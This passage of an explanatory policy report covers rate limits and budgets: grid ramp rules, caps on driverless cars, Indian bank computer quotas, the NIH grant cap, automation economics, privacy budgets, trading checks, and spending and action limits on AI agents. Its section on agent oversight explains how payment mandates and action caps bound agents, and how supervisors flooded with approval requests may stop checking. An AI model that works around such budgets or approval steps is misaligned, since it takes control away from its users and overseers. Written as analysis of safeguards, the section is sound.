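- A setting in NVIDIA's GB200 chips limits how fast their power rises and falls and keeps it above a floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power, the job used 10.5% more energy. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, which leaves a range of 20%, so a 100 MW job could not meet a limit of 10 MW.
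- Batteries or similar storage in the server racks can charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations. This wastes little energy but requires extra equipment.

The storage can be small if it only has to smooth the swings. If a job alternated between 100 MW and zero every second, holding the draw at a steady 50 MW would take about 14 kWh. Stopping the same job suddenly under a limit of 10 MW a minute would take 8,300 kWh, because the storage would have to absorb power for ten minutes after the chips had stopped. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage for the swings and chip controls for starting and stopping, with a monitor that slows or disconnects the job if dangerous frequencies appear. The evidence for storage and for the extra energy use comes from simulations, and NVIDIA sells the chips with the smoothing feature. However, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization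 of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports the use of software smoothing on a region-scale training cluster.

### New rules for data centres

ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2023) listed a section on ramp-rate limits for large loads among its proposed rule changes. In February 2026, ERCOT engineers Zhang and Rose proposed a limit on faster power swings in *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration*. It would prohibit a large load from repeatedly changing its power by more than 10 MW within any five seconds.

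Zhang and Rose based their limit on what generator shafts can endure. In their example, a shaft can endure a continuous twisting swing of 10% of its rating, and the generator's response magnifies electrical swings tenfold at the shaft. The electrical swing at the generator must therefore stay below 1%, or 1 MW for a 100 MW machine. A load some distance away can swing by more, because only part of its swing reaches any one generator. Zhang and Rose tested swings at points across the Texas grid and found that the number of affected power stations rose steeply with the size of the swing. They chose one simple figure partly so that each new data centre would not need a long study.

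This limit would still let a load rise by 2 MW a second, or 120 MW a minute, and occasional larger steps would not count. It is also the same for every site. Ten megawatts is 10% of a 100 MW data centre but 1% of a 1,000 MW one, so the largest sites would have to smooth their power use the most. ERCOT would need high-resolution meters to check compliance.

Data centres can also disturb the grid by disconnecting from it. When the voltage dips, their protective systems may switch them to backup power, which suddenly leaves the grid with more electricity than it needs. In 2026 data centres cut their demand on PJM, a grid in the eastern United States, by 3,000 MW within seconds (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*).

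Texas regulators approved a rule against this in July 2026. ERCOT's *Board Priority* (2026) requires large computing sites to "ride through" ordinary disturbances, for example by staying connected whenever the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. A site may cut its consumption during a deep voltage dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A 500 MW site that had dropped to zero would thus have to regain 450 MW in two seconds. Under a limit of 10% a minute, this would take nine minutes, and the grid would have surplus power throughout. The rule sets a minimum speed because a slow return would do the damage.

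ERCOT measures compliance at the site's delivery point. If a site fails to comply, its owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can disconnect the site at once if the risk is imminent. Sites already running by 14 November 2025 are exempt unless they make certain changes. Some other sites with agreements in place by that date are also exempt. Data centre companies asked for a later cut-off date, and a group of industrial customers argued that ERCOT had no authority over them.

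NERC, the North American grid reliability body, has so far mostly gathered information. It found that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data centre load it examined would behave in a disturbance (SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*). In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), telling grid planners to collect each site's expected maximum ramp rate, up and down. The alert sets no limit on that rate and carries no penalty for failing to act. In July the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year (POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load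 Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

All of these rules limit how data centres use electricity without restricting what AI is allowed to decide. A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW complies whether its systems are drafting birthday messages or deciding who gets a loan. The rules do not cap AI compute either, because a cluster can smooth its power draw and still do nearly as many calculations.

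## Legal ceilings on driverless cars, bank computers and grant applications

Three other rules have come closer than the grid limits to restricting how fast machines take over human work. US law limits how many cars without human controls a maker can sell in a year. In the 1980s Indian banks agreed with their unions on how many accounting machines they could install. And since 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, has limited how many grant applications a scientist can submit. Each rule limits the number of something simple, such as cars, and automation can continue in ways that aren't counted. Economists have used models to try to determine whether the benefits of slowing automation outweigh the harms.

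### The exemption for 2,500 cars a year

American safety standards assume that a car has a human driver, and they require equipment such as a brake pedal. A company that wants to sell a car without such controls needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The statute, on govinfo, allows exemptions on several grounds. One is financial hardship, for firms that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year of production. Another, better suited to driverless cars, is for vehicles that the maker shows, in a detailed analysis, to be at least as safe overall as ordinary ones. An exemption on any ground except hardship can cover no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period. It lasts up to two years, and NHTSA can renew it.

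The limit of 2,500 exempt cars a year is a rate limit with a rolling window, and it does not cap the fleet directly. If NHTSA kept renewing an exemption and each car lasted five years, the maker's fleet would level off at 12,500. The limit applies to each maker separately, so ten makers could sell 25,000 cars a year between them.

Congress wrote the limit long before driverless cars existed, for companies that needed time or a trial before meeting the standards. The online federal rules (eCFR) require a hardship applicant to estimate when its vehicles will comply or when it will stop making them. A robotaxi company doesn't plan to add a steering wheel later, so it needs renewals until the standards change.

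Few companies have obtained an exemption. In 2020 NHTSA let Nuro deploy up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles, which carry no people, over two years. General Motors applied in 2018 and 2022, and Ford in 2021, but both withdrew their applications. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial service for two years. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes this as the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Robomart, which makes a low-speed delivery vehicle, has a request under review, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

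The limit does not apply to driverless cars that keep their steering wheel and pedals. These cars can meet the standards even if nobody uses the controls, so their makers need no exemption and can sell any number. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, built its service on such cars. The law therefore limits how many cars can be sold without controls but sets no federal ceiling on how many can drive themselves. Early in July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. Most driverless cars on the road then had steering wheels, so a stricter exemption limit would have done little to prevent this.

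Counting vehicles also understates how much driving the machines do. If a private car covers 12,000 miles a year and a robotaxi covers 60,000, then 2,500 robotaxis cover as many miles as 12,500 private cars.

The limit of 2,500 cars reduces the harm if a design turns out to be unsafe, but it also restricts what anyone can learn. At 60,000 miles each, 2,500 robotaxis cover 150 million miles a year. There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about 1.8 deaths a year, and about one chance in six of having none. A year without deaths would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were safer than people. Less serious crashes are more common, so they allow a comparison sooner, but a system that avoids minor crashes need not be equally good at avoiding fatal ones.

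The Trump administration wants a higher limit or none. On 22 July 2026 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps". In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the limit in steps from 25,000 to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed it.

The leading bill of 2026 is the SELF DRIVE Act. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that it would let companies carry passengers and freight for pay under a testing permit. The transportation secretary could set reasonable limits on the number of vehicles and on revenue, place by place. The secretary could then adjust these limits to local experience, but could also relax them under pressure without a vote. As of May, the bill's prospects were unclear. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial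 Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that a House committee approved rules for driverless trucks by 62 votes to 2, while the committee responsible for car safety had advanced its own transport bill with no major provisions on automated vehicles.

NHTSA can weaken the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year without Congress. An interim rule lets vehicles qualify even if the maker built them before the exemption took effect, so a company can build up stock while it waits. Changing the standards themselves would be a bigger step, because each requirement NHTSA drops leaves fewer designs in need of an exemption. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. If NHTSA drops enough requirements, no driverless car will need an exemption, and the limit will stay in law without restricting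 them.

### Machine quotas in Indian banks

The Indian agreements limited bank computers much more tightly. In the early 1980s very few Indian banks had their own computers, and several hired computer time from outside firms. On 8 September 1983 three unions and the managements of 58 banks signed an agreement that covered computers, as a minister confirmed in the *Written Answers* (1984) of the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament. A second agreement followed on 29 March 1987.

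The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989) sets out the main terms of both. The machines at issue were mostly ledger-posting machines, small computers that updated customers' accounts. A voucher is a slip that records one transaction.

| | 1983 agreement | 1987 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One large computer per bank in each centre | 3,500 branch machines by September 1987, then 5,700 by September 1989 |
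| Power | Large computers no bigger than the central bank's own | Branch machines with up to 256 kilobytes of memory |
| Place | Little use at rural and semi-urban branches, unless they had more than 15 clerks | No rural or semi-urban branches, and elsewhere only those with at least 1,000 vouchers a day (750 at smaller banks) |
| Work | Listed tasks, such as savings accounts and payroll | One task per machine, with about 400 vouchers a day or 2,200 savings accounts |
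| Staff | No dismissals, and displaced staff to get work in the same city or town | An extra 350 rupees a month for machine operators |

The 1987 agreement used a better measure than the American car limit. A limit on the number of machines alone would have let the banks buy faster ones and do more work on each. By also fixing the memory, tasks and number of vouchers per machine, the unions limited how much work the machines could take over. At 400 vouchers a day each, 5,700 machines could handle about 2.3 million. The banks divided the 5,700 machines in proportion to their deposits at the end of 1985, so each bank's share was settled in advance. Any bank could exceed the limits if its own union agreed.

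These terms cut the banks' target to 5,700 machines. In 1984 a committee under Chakravarthi Rangarajan, then deputy governor of the central bank, had proposed 30,000 machines in 8,500 branches by 1989.

By the end of September 1989 the banks had installed 4,776 machines, or 84% of the ceiling, and only 3,409 were in live use. The Reserve Bank of India lists obstacles besides the ceiling, including power shortages, cramped branches, a lack of suitable software and an industry with hardly half a dozen suppliers at the start. A dispute over what the 1983 agreement meant had also caused delay. The ceiling may still have stopped particular banks that had used up their share, but the industry as a whole never reached it.

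Part of the case for moving beyond the permitted machines was their poor design. Each machine worked alone and did one task, so customers had to go to the counter for that task and staff had to repeat some of the bookkeeping in the back office. Deposits and lending were also growing by 17% a year. Rangarajan's second committee therefore recommended computerising all the work at 2,000 to 2,500 busy branches between 1990 and 1994, starting with about 500 of the largest. The plan was still selective, covering only 6 or 7% of branches, and the government told the Lok Sabha (1990) that it would consult the unions before carrying it out.

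Progress stayed slow after the two-year quota ran out. Rangarajan (1993), in *Growth of Computerisation in the Banking Industry*, reported 6,249 ledger machines by March of that year, past the old ceiling but only 31% more than in 1989. Just 28 branches had begun full computerisation. He told bankers that the need for the technology was settled and that the remaining question was "how much, how quickly and what type". He promised that the programme would not reduce employment, and argued that more efficient banks would grow faster and hire more people.

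The All India Reserve Bank Workers' Organisation (1993) was not persuaded. In a leaflet for a day of protest that March, it demanded an end to both "indiscreet computerisation" and a ban on recruitment. The demands are connected because a promise not to dismiss anyone does not help people the bank never hires.

Computerisation then sped up. According to a written answer in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1996), 19 banks had a total of 958 fully computerised branches, and service had generally improved. The agreements had given existing staff several years and a guarantee of work. It is hard to tell how much of the delay the agreements caused, because poor infrastructure also held the banks back, and progress remained slow after the national quota had expired.

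### Six grant applications a year

In July 2025 the NIH announced that, starting that September, it would accept no more than six applications per investigator in a calendar year. It had seen some scientists submit very large numbers, apparently with the help of AI, and one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency argued that this put an unfair strain on its review system, and noted that few investigators averaged more than six a year. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, including those that name the scientist as one of several lead investigators, but not training or conference grants.

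The limit deals with competition that can leave everyone worse off. If 1,000 scientists each submit two equally good applications for 200 grants, each application has a 10% chance. A scientist who uses AI to submit 40 while the others still submit two can expect nearly four grants instead of 0.2. If everyone submits 40, each can again expect 0.2 grants, but reviewers have to read 40,000 applications instead of 2,000.

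With a limit of six, the reviewers in this example would face at most 6,000 proposals, still three times the original number. A limit set well above the average stops the extreme cases but lets everyone else gradually submit more, and AI makes that easier by cutting the time it takes to write a proposal.

The rule's main attraction is that it can be enforced without finding out who used AI. Like the software quotas that cap how many actions an AI agent may take, it requires only a count. Under the same NIH notice, applications "substantially developed by AI" are also not considered the applicant's own ideas. Enforcing that provision does require detecting AI use, and software for recognising AI writing misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing.

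The limit is crude, though. It applies equally to a scientist who writes every word by hand and one who writes none. When most applications fail, scientists often resubmit, and each resubmission counts as one of the six. Counting joint applications against every lead investigator gives busy scientists a reason to turn down collaborations. A laboratory with several senior members can also spread its applications among them.

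There are no clear results yet, because 2026 is the first full calendar year under the limit and changes in NIH budgets and funding rules have also affected applications. Even a fall in numbers would not show that the remaining proposals were better. The limit most directly protects reviewers' time, and so the chance that a person reads each proposal with some care. It still leaves scientists free to delegate all the writing of up to six proposals a year.

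### Giving displaced workers time

None of these rules came from an economic calculation of the best speed. Economists who have made such calculations for automation in general mostly find a case for slowing it temporarily, usually with a tax rather than a quota.

Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo published one version in 2022. They assume that a new technology (or a surge of cheap imports) reduces the demand for certain workers, who can move to other work only gradually. Until enough of them move, too many people compete for the remaining jobs and their wages fall. A slower change has the same eventual outcome but causes smaller losses during the transition.

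Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, and 10 a year can retire or retrain. If machines take over 50 jobs at once, 50 workers are surplus at first and none after five years, which adds up to 125 worker-years of surplus labour. If machines take over 10 jobs a year, there is never a surplus, but firms wait an average of two and a half years for each of the 50 machines and give up 125 machine-years of savings.

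Lehr and Restrepo allow for income taxes and assistance programmes but assume that these cannot compensate everyone fully, which makes it worthwhile to slow automation somewhat. A small tax on machines deters the firms for which a machine was barely cheaper than a worker, so little output is lost, while all the workers in the occupation benefit from higher wages. As the tax rises, it blocks more valuable machines, and the loss from delay grows faster than the benefit. The best tax therefore starts early and falls as workers move to other occupations.

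On this reasoning, the right speed depends on how quickly people can change jobs, and the case for a limit is weaker where they don't have to. The Indian banks had promised to keep their staff, so faster computerisation would have threatened future recruits more than existing clerks. If AI spreads slowly anyway, as some researchers expect, workers already have much of the time that the tax would give them.

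Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found a reason to slow automation that does not depend on a wish to help the poor. In their model, displaced workers retrain slowly and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms decide how much to automate by comparing today's costs with later profits, discounted at the market interest rate. That rate reflects how people with savings value income this year, but displaced workers who are short of money value it much more highly.

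Suppose a round of automation costs people 100 this year and brings them 108 next year. At an interest rate of 4%, the 108 is worth about 104 today, so firms go ahead. But a displaced worker who would give up 120 next year to have 100 now values the 108 at only 90 today. If the same people bear the loss and receive the gain, they would have been better off if the automation had started later.

Beraja and Zorzi conclude that firms automate considerably too fast, and that slowing them helps even when the government provides fairly generous social insurance. Delay lowers output in later years, and part of that loss falls on younger workers who would never have held the old jobs. Their argument applies only until displaced workers have found new work. After that, a permanent ceiling would only reduce output. If governments could lend or give displaced workers enough to live on, the delay would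 be unnecessary.

### Waiting to learn about the risk

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider the danger of misuse or disaster instead of lost wages. In their 2023 model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may also cause serious damage, and society learns over time whether it will. A sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to go back, so adopting it early means taking a risk that waiting a little might have avoided.

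A stripped-down version of the argument fits in two lines. Let $\mu$ be the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and suppose that a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of $\lambda$ a year. If a sector gains $g$ a year from the technology and would lose $D$ in a disaster, it should adopt once

$$g \ge \lambda\,\mu(t)\,D.$$

As years pass without a disaster, the probability falls:

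$$\mu(t)=\frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}+1-\mu_0}.$$

With an even chance of danger and a disaster rate of 10% a year, a sector should adopt at once if a disaster would do damage equal to 20 years of gains. It should wait about 7 years if the damage would equal 30 years of gains, and about 16 years if it would equal 60. Adoption across the economy is therefore gradual, even though each sector switches in a single step.

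In the full model, the best path for adoption starts slowly and speeds up. It can also be best to adopt a technology more slowly if it is improving faster. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gain, rapid improvement makes a future disaster larger relative to what the technology earns today. Firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt too early. A single tax for every sector helps, but it generally cannot make the riskier sectors adopt later, as they should. A regulator needs different rules for different sectors to do that.

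If the technology in the example was safe all along, the sector that waited 7 years has lost 7 years of gains for nothing. Waiting may also teach less than it does in the simple version, where evidence arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Much of the evidence about a robotaxi comes from driving it, so too tight a limit would postpone the information that might justify raising it.

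### When lost wages reduce demand

The models so far treat delay as protection for particular people or sectors. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, argues that fast adoption of AI could also cause a general slump. He assumes that people spend a larger share of wages than of income from capital. When a firm replaces workers, total wages fall and so does spending. Other firms then sell less than they expected, and cut costs by automating further. In the opposite direction, AI creates new tasks for people. The share of income that goes to labour, $s_L$, changes at the rate

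$$\dot{s}_L = -d\,f - \beta\pi + \rho.$$

Here $d$ is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated, and $f$ is the direct effect of replacing workers. The variable $\pi$ is the shortfall in sales, $\beta$ is how strongly firms react to it, and $\rho$ is the rate at which new tasks appear.

Chen describes three outcomes. If new tasks appear fast enough, labour keeps its share. If they don't, the share may settle at a lower level, or the loop of falling wages and falling sales may take over and drive it towards zero unless the government steps in. A threshold for how fast AI capability grows separates the last two outcomes. Adoption affects this threshold, which is higher when $d$ is low, but the threshold doesn't limit the speed of adoption itself.

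Adoption follows an S-shaped curve with a speed parameter $\kappa$ and a ceiling that Chen puts at 80% of automatable tasks. The curve rises by at most $0.8\kappa/4$ a year, so with $\kappa=0.5$ firms would automate 10% of automatable tasks in the peak year. A rate limit of 5% a year would halve that peak and give training, tax systems and new occupations more time to catch up.

The effect on spending can be large. Suppose people spend 70% of wages and 30% of capital income, and labour's share of output falls from 60% to 50%. Consumption drops from 54% to 50% of output, so output has to grow by 8% to keep consumption level. Chen adds that the best-paid fifth of Americans account for about 59% of consumer spending and do much of the office work that AI can take over.

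However, the proof of the threshold is inconsistent. It requires falling sales to push labour's share down further, but in Chen's equation for small disturbances, the sales effect pulls the share back towards its starting point. The sales shortfall is also defined as the gap between expected and actual demand, so the loop would lose its force if firms saw the decline coming. This suggests that a steady, announced pace of automation might do less harm than an erratic one with the same average.

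The threshold also doesn't account for the output and cheaper goods lost when adoption is slower. Chen accepts that falling prices could make up for some of the lost wages. Government transfers could support spending without slowing adoption.

Chen's early evidence is thin. Across 22 occupation groups, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 where exposure to AI was higher, but the same was true between 2015 and 2019, before current AI systems existed. The difference between the two periods is not statistically significant. Chen calls the work a stress test rather than a forecast.

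## Budgets enforced by software on data queries, trading and AI agents

A program can enforce a budget more strictly than a permit office or a bank manager, because it can count every use exactly and block any that would exceed the limit. Owners of sensitive data, stockbrokers and developers of AI agents all use such budgets. They work well when a single program tracks every use and nobody can easily renew or raise them, but these conditions often don't hold, even inside a single company.

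### The privacy budget

Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients have diabetes, without showing them any records. If the answer is 412 on Monday and 413 on Tuesday, and the only change in between was that one patient joined, the researchers can tell that the new patient has diabetes. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each answer and limiting how much all the answers together can reveal about one person.

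Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of a database that differ only in one person's data, and let $M$ be the program that gives the noisy answers. Its privacy loss is at most $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if, for every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one person's data can make any answer at most about 10% more likely. With $\varepsilon=1$, it can make an answer up to 2.7 times as likely, and with $\varepsilon=16$ up to nearly 9 million times, which guarantees almost no privacy. A smaller $\varepsilon$ protects privacy better but makes the answers less accurate. A noisy count is typically off by about $1/\varepsilon$, which is 10 patients at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and one at $\varepsilon=1$.

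The losses from separate answers add up, a rule called basic composition. Each answer at 0.1 multiplies the ratio of probabilities by at most $e^{0.1}$, so ten of them multiply it by at most $e^{1}$. A hospital with a total budget of 1 can therefore answer ten queries at 0.1 each, and the program refuses the eleventh. The hospital could also use the whole budget on one accurate answer.

For long series of queries the simple sum is too pessimistic, because the noise makes some answers less revealing than the worst case. If the hospital accepts a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, the total loss from $k$ queries is at most

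$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

For 1,000 queries at 0.1 each and a $\delta$ of 1 in 100,000, this gives about 26 instead of 100. For ten queries it gives 1.6, which is worse than the simple sum of 1, so the hospital would keep using the sum.

Nobody can withdraw an answer once researchers have seen it. The privacy loss is permanent, so the budget for a dataset should apply for as long as the dataset exists.

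### Apple's daily renewal

In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect data from its customers' devices, in a way that protected them even from Apple. Each device adds noise to a record before sending it. Apple did not publish its choice of $\varepsilon$, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by taking the software apart and changing its settings. They found these allowances for the four uses that Apple had first announced:

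| Type of data | Privacy loss per record | Records a day | Loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The software kept a balance for each type of data. It subtracted one for every record sent and topped the balance up each day. The privacy loss per record was modest, but the total had no limit. At a maximum of 16 per day, it could reach $16\times365=5{,}840$ after a year. On the Macs that Tang and colleagues tested, the daily maximum was 6 because the links were not yet in use. Unused allowance also carried over. A user who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send ten records on each of the next two days.

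This is the standard example of a budget that failed because of its time window. Every part of the meter worked, but daily renewal made the cumulative budget closer to a rate limit, even though the harm accumulates from one day to the next.

A simplified case shows why renewal matters. With $\varepsilon=1$, a device can report a yes-or-no fact correctly 73% of the time, so one report reveals little about its owner. If the device sends a fresh report on the same fact every day for 31 days, the majority answer will be right more than 99% of the time.

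Apple has a partial defence, because it does not attach a user or device identifier to the reports. This should make it harder to collect a single person's reports, though Tang and colleagues left open how much it helps. The defence also relies on how Apple handles the data, and differential privacy was supposed to make such reliance unnecessary.

Apple could also raise the allowance without telling anyone. It doubled the daily allowance for new words between two versions of its Mac system, and a test version of its next phone software allowed at least 29 more units of privacy loss a day. Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish the rate and to set sensible daily and lifetime limits. Their findings describe software from 2016 and 2017, and Apple may have changed it since.

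### Checking orders before they reach the market

Trading programs can lose money faster than people can react, so in 2010 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule. The rule requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or let customers do so, to check their exposure before each order goes out.

The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate" for each customer and for itself. The broker's systems must reject any order that would exceed those thresholds, any that looks like a duplicate, and any whose price or size suggests a mistake, either singly or over a short period. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

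The aggregate threshold applies to money at risk, so when a broker sells shares it had bought, its exposure falls and it can trade again, much as a pollution increment becomes available again when emissions fall. The rule gives no figure for the threshold, and Mondaq reports that SEC staff leave the amount to the broker's "reasonable business judgment".

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had no automatic firm-wide check of this kind. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

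Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature, unused since 2003, relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old feature. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old feature.

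When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, 212 of them triggered the old feature on the eighth server. Each order was for a fixed number of shares, in effect a small budget, but the server no longer tracked how much of that budget had been used, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades and built up positions of roughly $6.65 billion, or $2.5 million a second on average.

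Most of the missing safeguards were simple ones:

- The unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average rate, trading would have passed that limit in under a second, but Knight had not linked it to the program that sent the orders.
- Managers saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
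- An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.
- While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began to use the old feature too.

The automatic limit would not have had to be very precise. Knight's loss was about 7% of the positions it had built up. A $500 million limit would have stopped the router after about three and a half minutes, and a 7% loss on positions of that size would have been $35 million. A much lower limit might have blocked ordinary business at such a large broker. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profits and losses.

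The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists related mistakes that brokers still make. Some firms raised their thresholds during the day without approval, or never returned them to the original value. Others used several separate control systems and did not add up each customer's activity across them. FINRA recommends "hard" blocks that stop an order, and a written procedure for approving and reversing temporary increases.

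### Spending limits for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and some agents can now spend their users' money. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common set of rules for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch. The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, has since taken over work on the protocol.

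AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user signs a "mandate" that states the limits and then leaves. When the agent finds tickets, it signs a second mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates. The company that supplies the payment details checks the second mandate against the first before releasing the details.

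The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a level threshold, a rate limit and a cumulative budget:

| Limit | What the checking company compares |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of this payment with a minimum and a maximum |
| Recurrence | The time since the last payment with a set frequency, such as monthly, and the number of payments so far with a maximum |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate with a maximum total |

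In the documentation's sample figures, an agent may make up to twelve monthly payments of at most $100.50 each, within a total budget of $1,000. Nine payments of $100.50 come to $904.50. The checking company would refuse a tenth of the same size because it would bring the total to $1,005, even though the agent had three monthly payments left.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code to do the checking, since an AI model might misjudge or be persuaded. It also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent receives a signed refusal when a check fails. Some refusals end the attempt, but in other cases, such as when the company cannot confirm that a purchase meets the limits, the agent may ask the user for direct approval. A limit that the company's software does not recognise counts as failed.

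The protocol has a weakness at the step before these checks, when the agent drafts the mandate, including its limits, and the user approves it on a separate screen. A user in a hurry may sign a mandate with limits far higher than the task needs, and the software will then enforce those limits.

Software from the payment company Dakota blocks some other ways of getting round a budget. It caps both what an agent can pay each payee and what it can spend in total, because an agent held only to the payee caps could exceed its overall limit by paying many different people. A scheduled payment counts towards the budget for the period when it falls due, so an agent cannot commit the same money twice. When a customer changes the type of payee an agent may pay, spending from the current period still counts towards the overall cap. Customers cannot change the length of the period, because that would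 move past spending into different periods.

### Limits on actions, tokens and running time

Many agents do work that involves no payments, so developers also limit how much an agent can do before a person has to step in. The limit may be on actions (such as opening a file or sending an email), on running time, or on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The developer or customer usually sets the limit in the program that runs the agent. When the agent reaches the limit, the program stops it or waits for someone to approve more.

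Counts of actions, tokens and hours can be exact, but none measures how much the agent has decided. Reading a file and deleting a customer database may each count as one action. A limit on tokens or hours also becomes looser as models improve, because a better model gets more done with the same allowance. A company that kept a one-hour limit for several years could end up handing over much more work to its agents.

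Approving agents' actions takes more of a supervisor's time as the number of agents grows. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and needs approval after every 50, its supervisor gets 12 requests an hour. A supervisor of ten such agents gets a request every 30 seconds on average, and at that rate will probably approve most of them without checking much. A higher limit leaves more time to check each request but lets each agent do more between checks.

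### Reminders for users of AI companions

Governments have begun to count the time people spend with AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a service must give users a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use, and another if they show signs of dependency. The rules cover "sustained emotional interaction" but not customer service, work assistance or education.

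New York has had a similar requirement since 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the text of the law, requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, given at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice is required at most once a day. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the penalty at up to $15,000 a day. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* compares this law with California's, which requires a break reminder every three hours, but only for users the company knows to be minors.

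These rules require reminders but do not cap use. A New Yorker who talks to an AI companion for twelve hours sees a few notices and can carry on. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, defends the notices in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argues that people start to treat a chatbot as human even though they know it is artificial, and that an interruption can check a growing attachment. That is plausible, but the rules don't require companies to show that the notices lead anyone to stop.

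The reminders also depend on what counts as continuous use. New York's law does not define when one interaction ends and another begins, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out. If a short break resets the count, someone could spend ten hours a day with a companion in six sessions of 100 minutes and never trigger China's two-hour reminder. A daily total would avoid this. Some Chinese apps seem to keep one already, since a student in Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026) describes pop-ups that show how long she has chatted each day.

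In China, other changes probably affected use more than the reminders did. The new rules ban virtual partners for minors. Before the rules took effect, three of the largest services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended the features that let users create their own companions. CNA's *'Like my lover'* reports that users saved their chat histories and said goodbye. A 16-year-old told Global Times that he stopped using Doubao's companions after the suspension. But some minors have found ways around the safeguards on other apps.

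### Why local budgets do not add up to a limit for society

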